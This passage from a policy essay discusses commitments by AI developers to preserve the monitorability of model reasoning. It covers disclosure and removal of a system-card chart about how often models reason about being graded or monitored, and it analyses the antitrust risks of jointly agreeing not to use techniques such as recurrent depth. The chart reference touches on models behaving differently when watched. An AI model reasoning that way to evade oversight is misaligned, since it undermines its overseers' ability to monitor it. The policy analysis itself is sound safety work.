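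The rule would not have stopped the release, though it might have affected sales. The Stack, a technology news site, suggested that the loss of monitorability could be an obstacle for European Union organizations that wanted to try Astra.

A disclosure promise would also need to cover changes after publication. On September 9, OpenAI removed a chart from the system card that compared how often models reason about being graded or monitored. It said it wanted to reduce confusion, listed the removal in a public log and added examples. That may have made the card clearer, but a company with worse intentions could do the same to withdraw an embarrassing comparison. Requiring companies to keep old versions available would prevent this with almost no effort.

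### When competitors agree not to use a technique

A joint promise raises a legal problem that a single company's promise doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed never to use recurrent depth, and it turned out to make models much cheaper, a customer could argue that they had conspired to keep a better product off the market.

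A safety purpose might not be enough to defend the agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept this as a defense. Agreements that don't involve prices can also break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers should have a stronger case because they would be agreeing to do more for safety rather than less for the environment, but they would still be limiting competition over technology.

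Courts usually weigh a safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition. Developers could argue that customers can't inspect a model's training and would buy more if they trusted a common standard. How they wrote the standard would also matter. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with people who voted against a rival plastic product, supposedly because of fire risk. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable. If established AI developers voted to ban a newcomer's cheaper design, their conduct would look similar.

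The three kinds of promise carry different antitrust risks. A joint design rule is the riskiest because it bars every company from using a technique, even a company that has found a safe way to use it. A rule about test results lets each company choose its own design as long as its monitors work. Disclosure restricts competition least, but rivals that exchanged secret design plans could create a new antitrust problem. They could avoid it by publishing the figures or giving the details only to an outside evaluator.

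Developers could also make separate promises. Companies that independently adopt the same policy haven't made an agreement, even if each hopes the others will follow. But a company that publicly offers to hold back if its rivals do the same comes closer to inviting an agreement, so lawyers may prefer promises without conditions. A company that makes an unconditional promise, though, risks falling behind rivals that don't hold back.

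An independent standards body with open membership and fair voting would be legally safer than a private pact between chief executives. A 2004 law limits the damages such a body can face if it notifies the government of its work, but the law doesn't protect the companies taking part. Those companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to their plan, though a favorable answer wouldn't stop a private lawsuit. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't make an unlawful agreement legal either.

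Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement that developers shouldn't use models that fail his test, or that the government should legislate on the matter. Asking for legislation is legally safer because US courts generally protect joint lobbying by competitors, even for a law that would restrict competition. A law would also bind companies that refused to sign.
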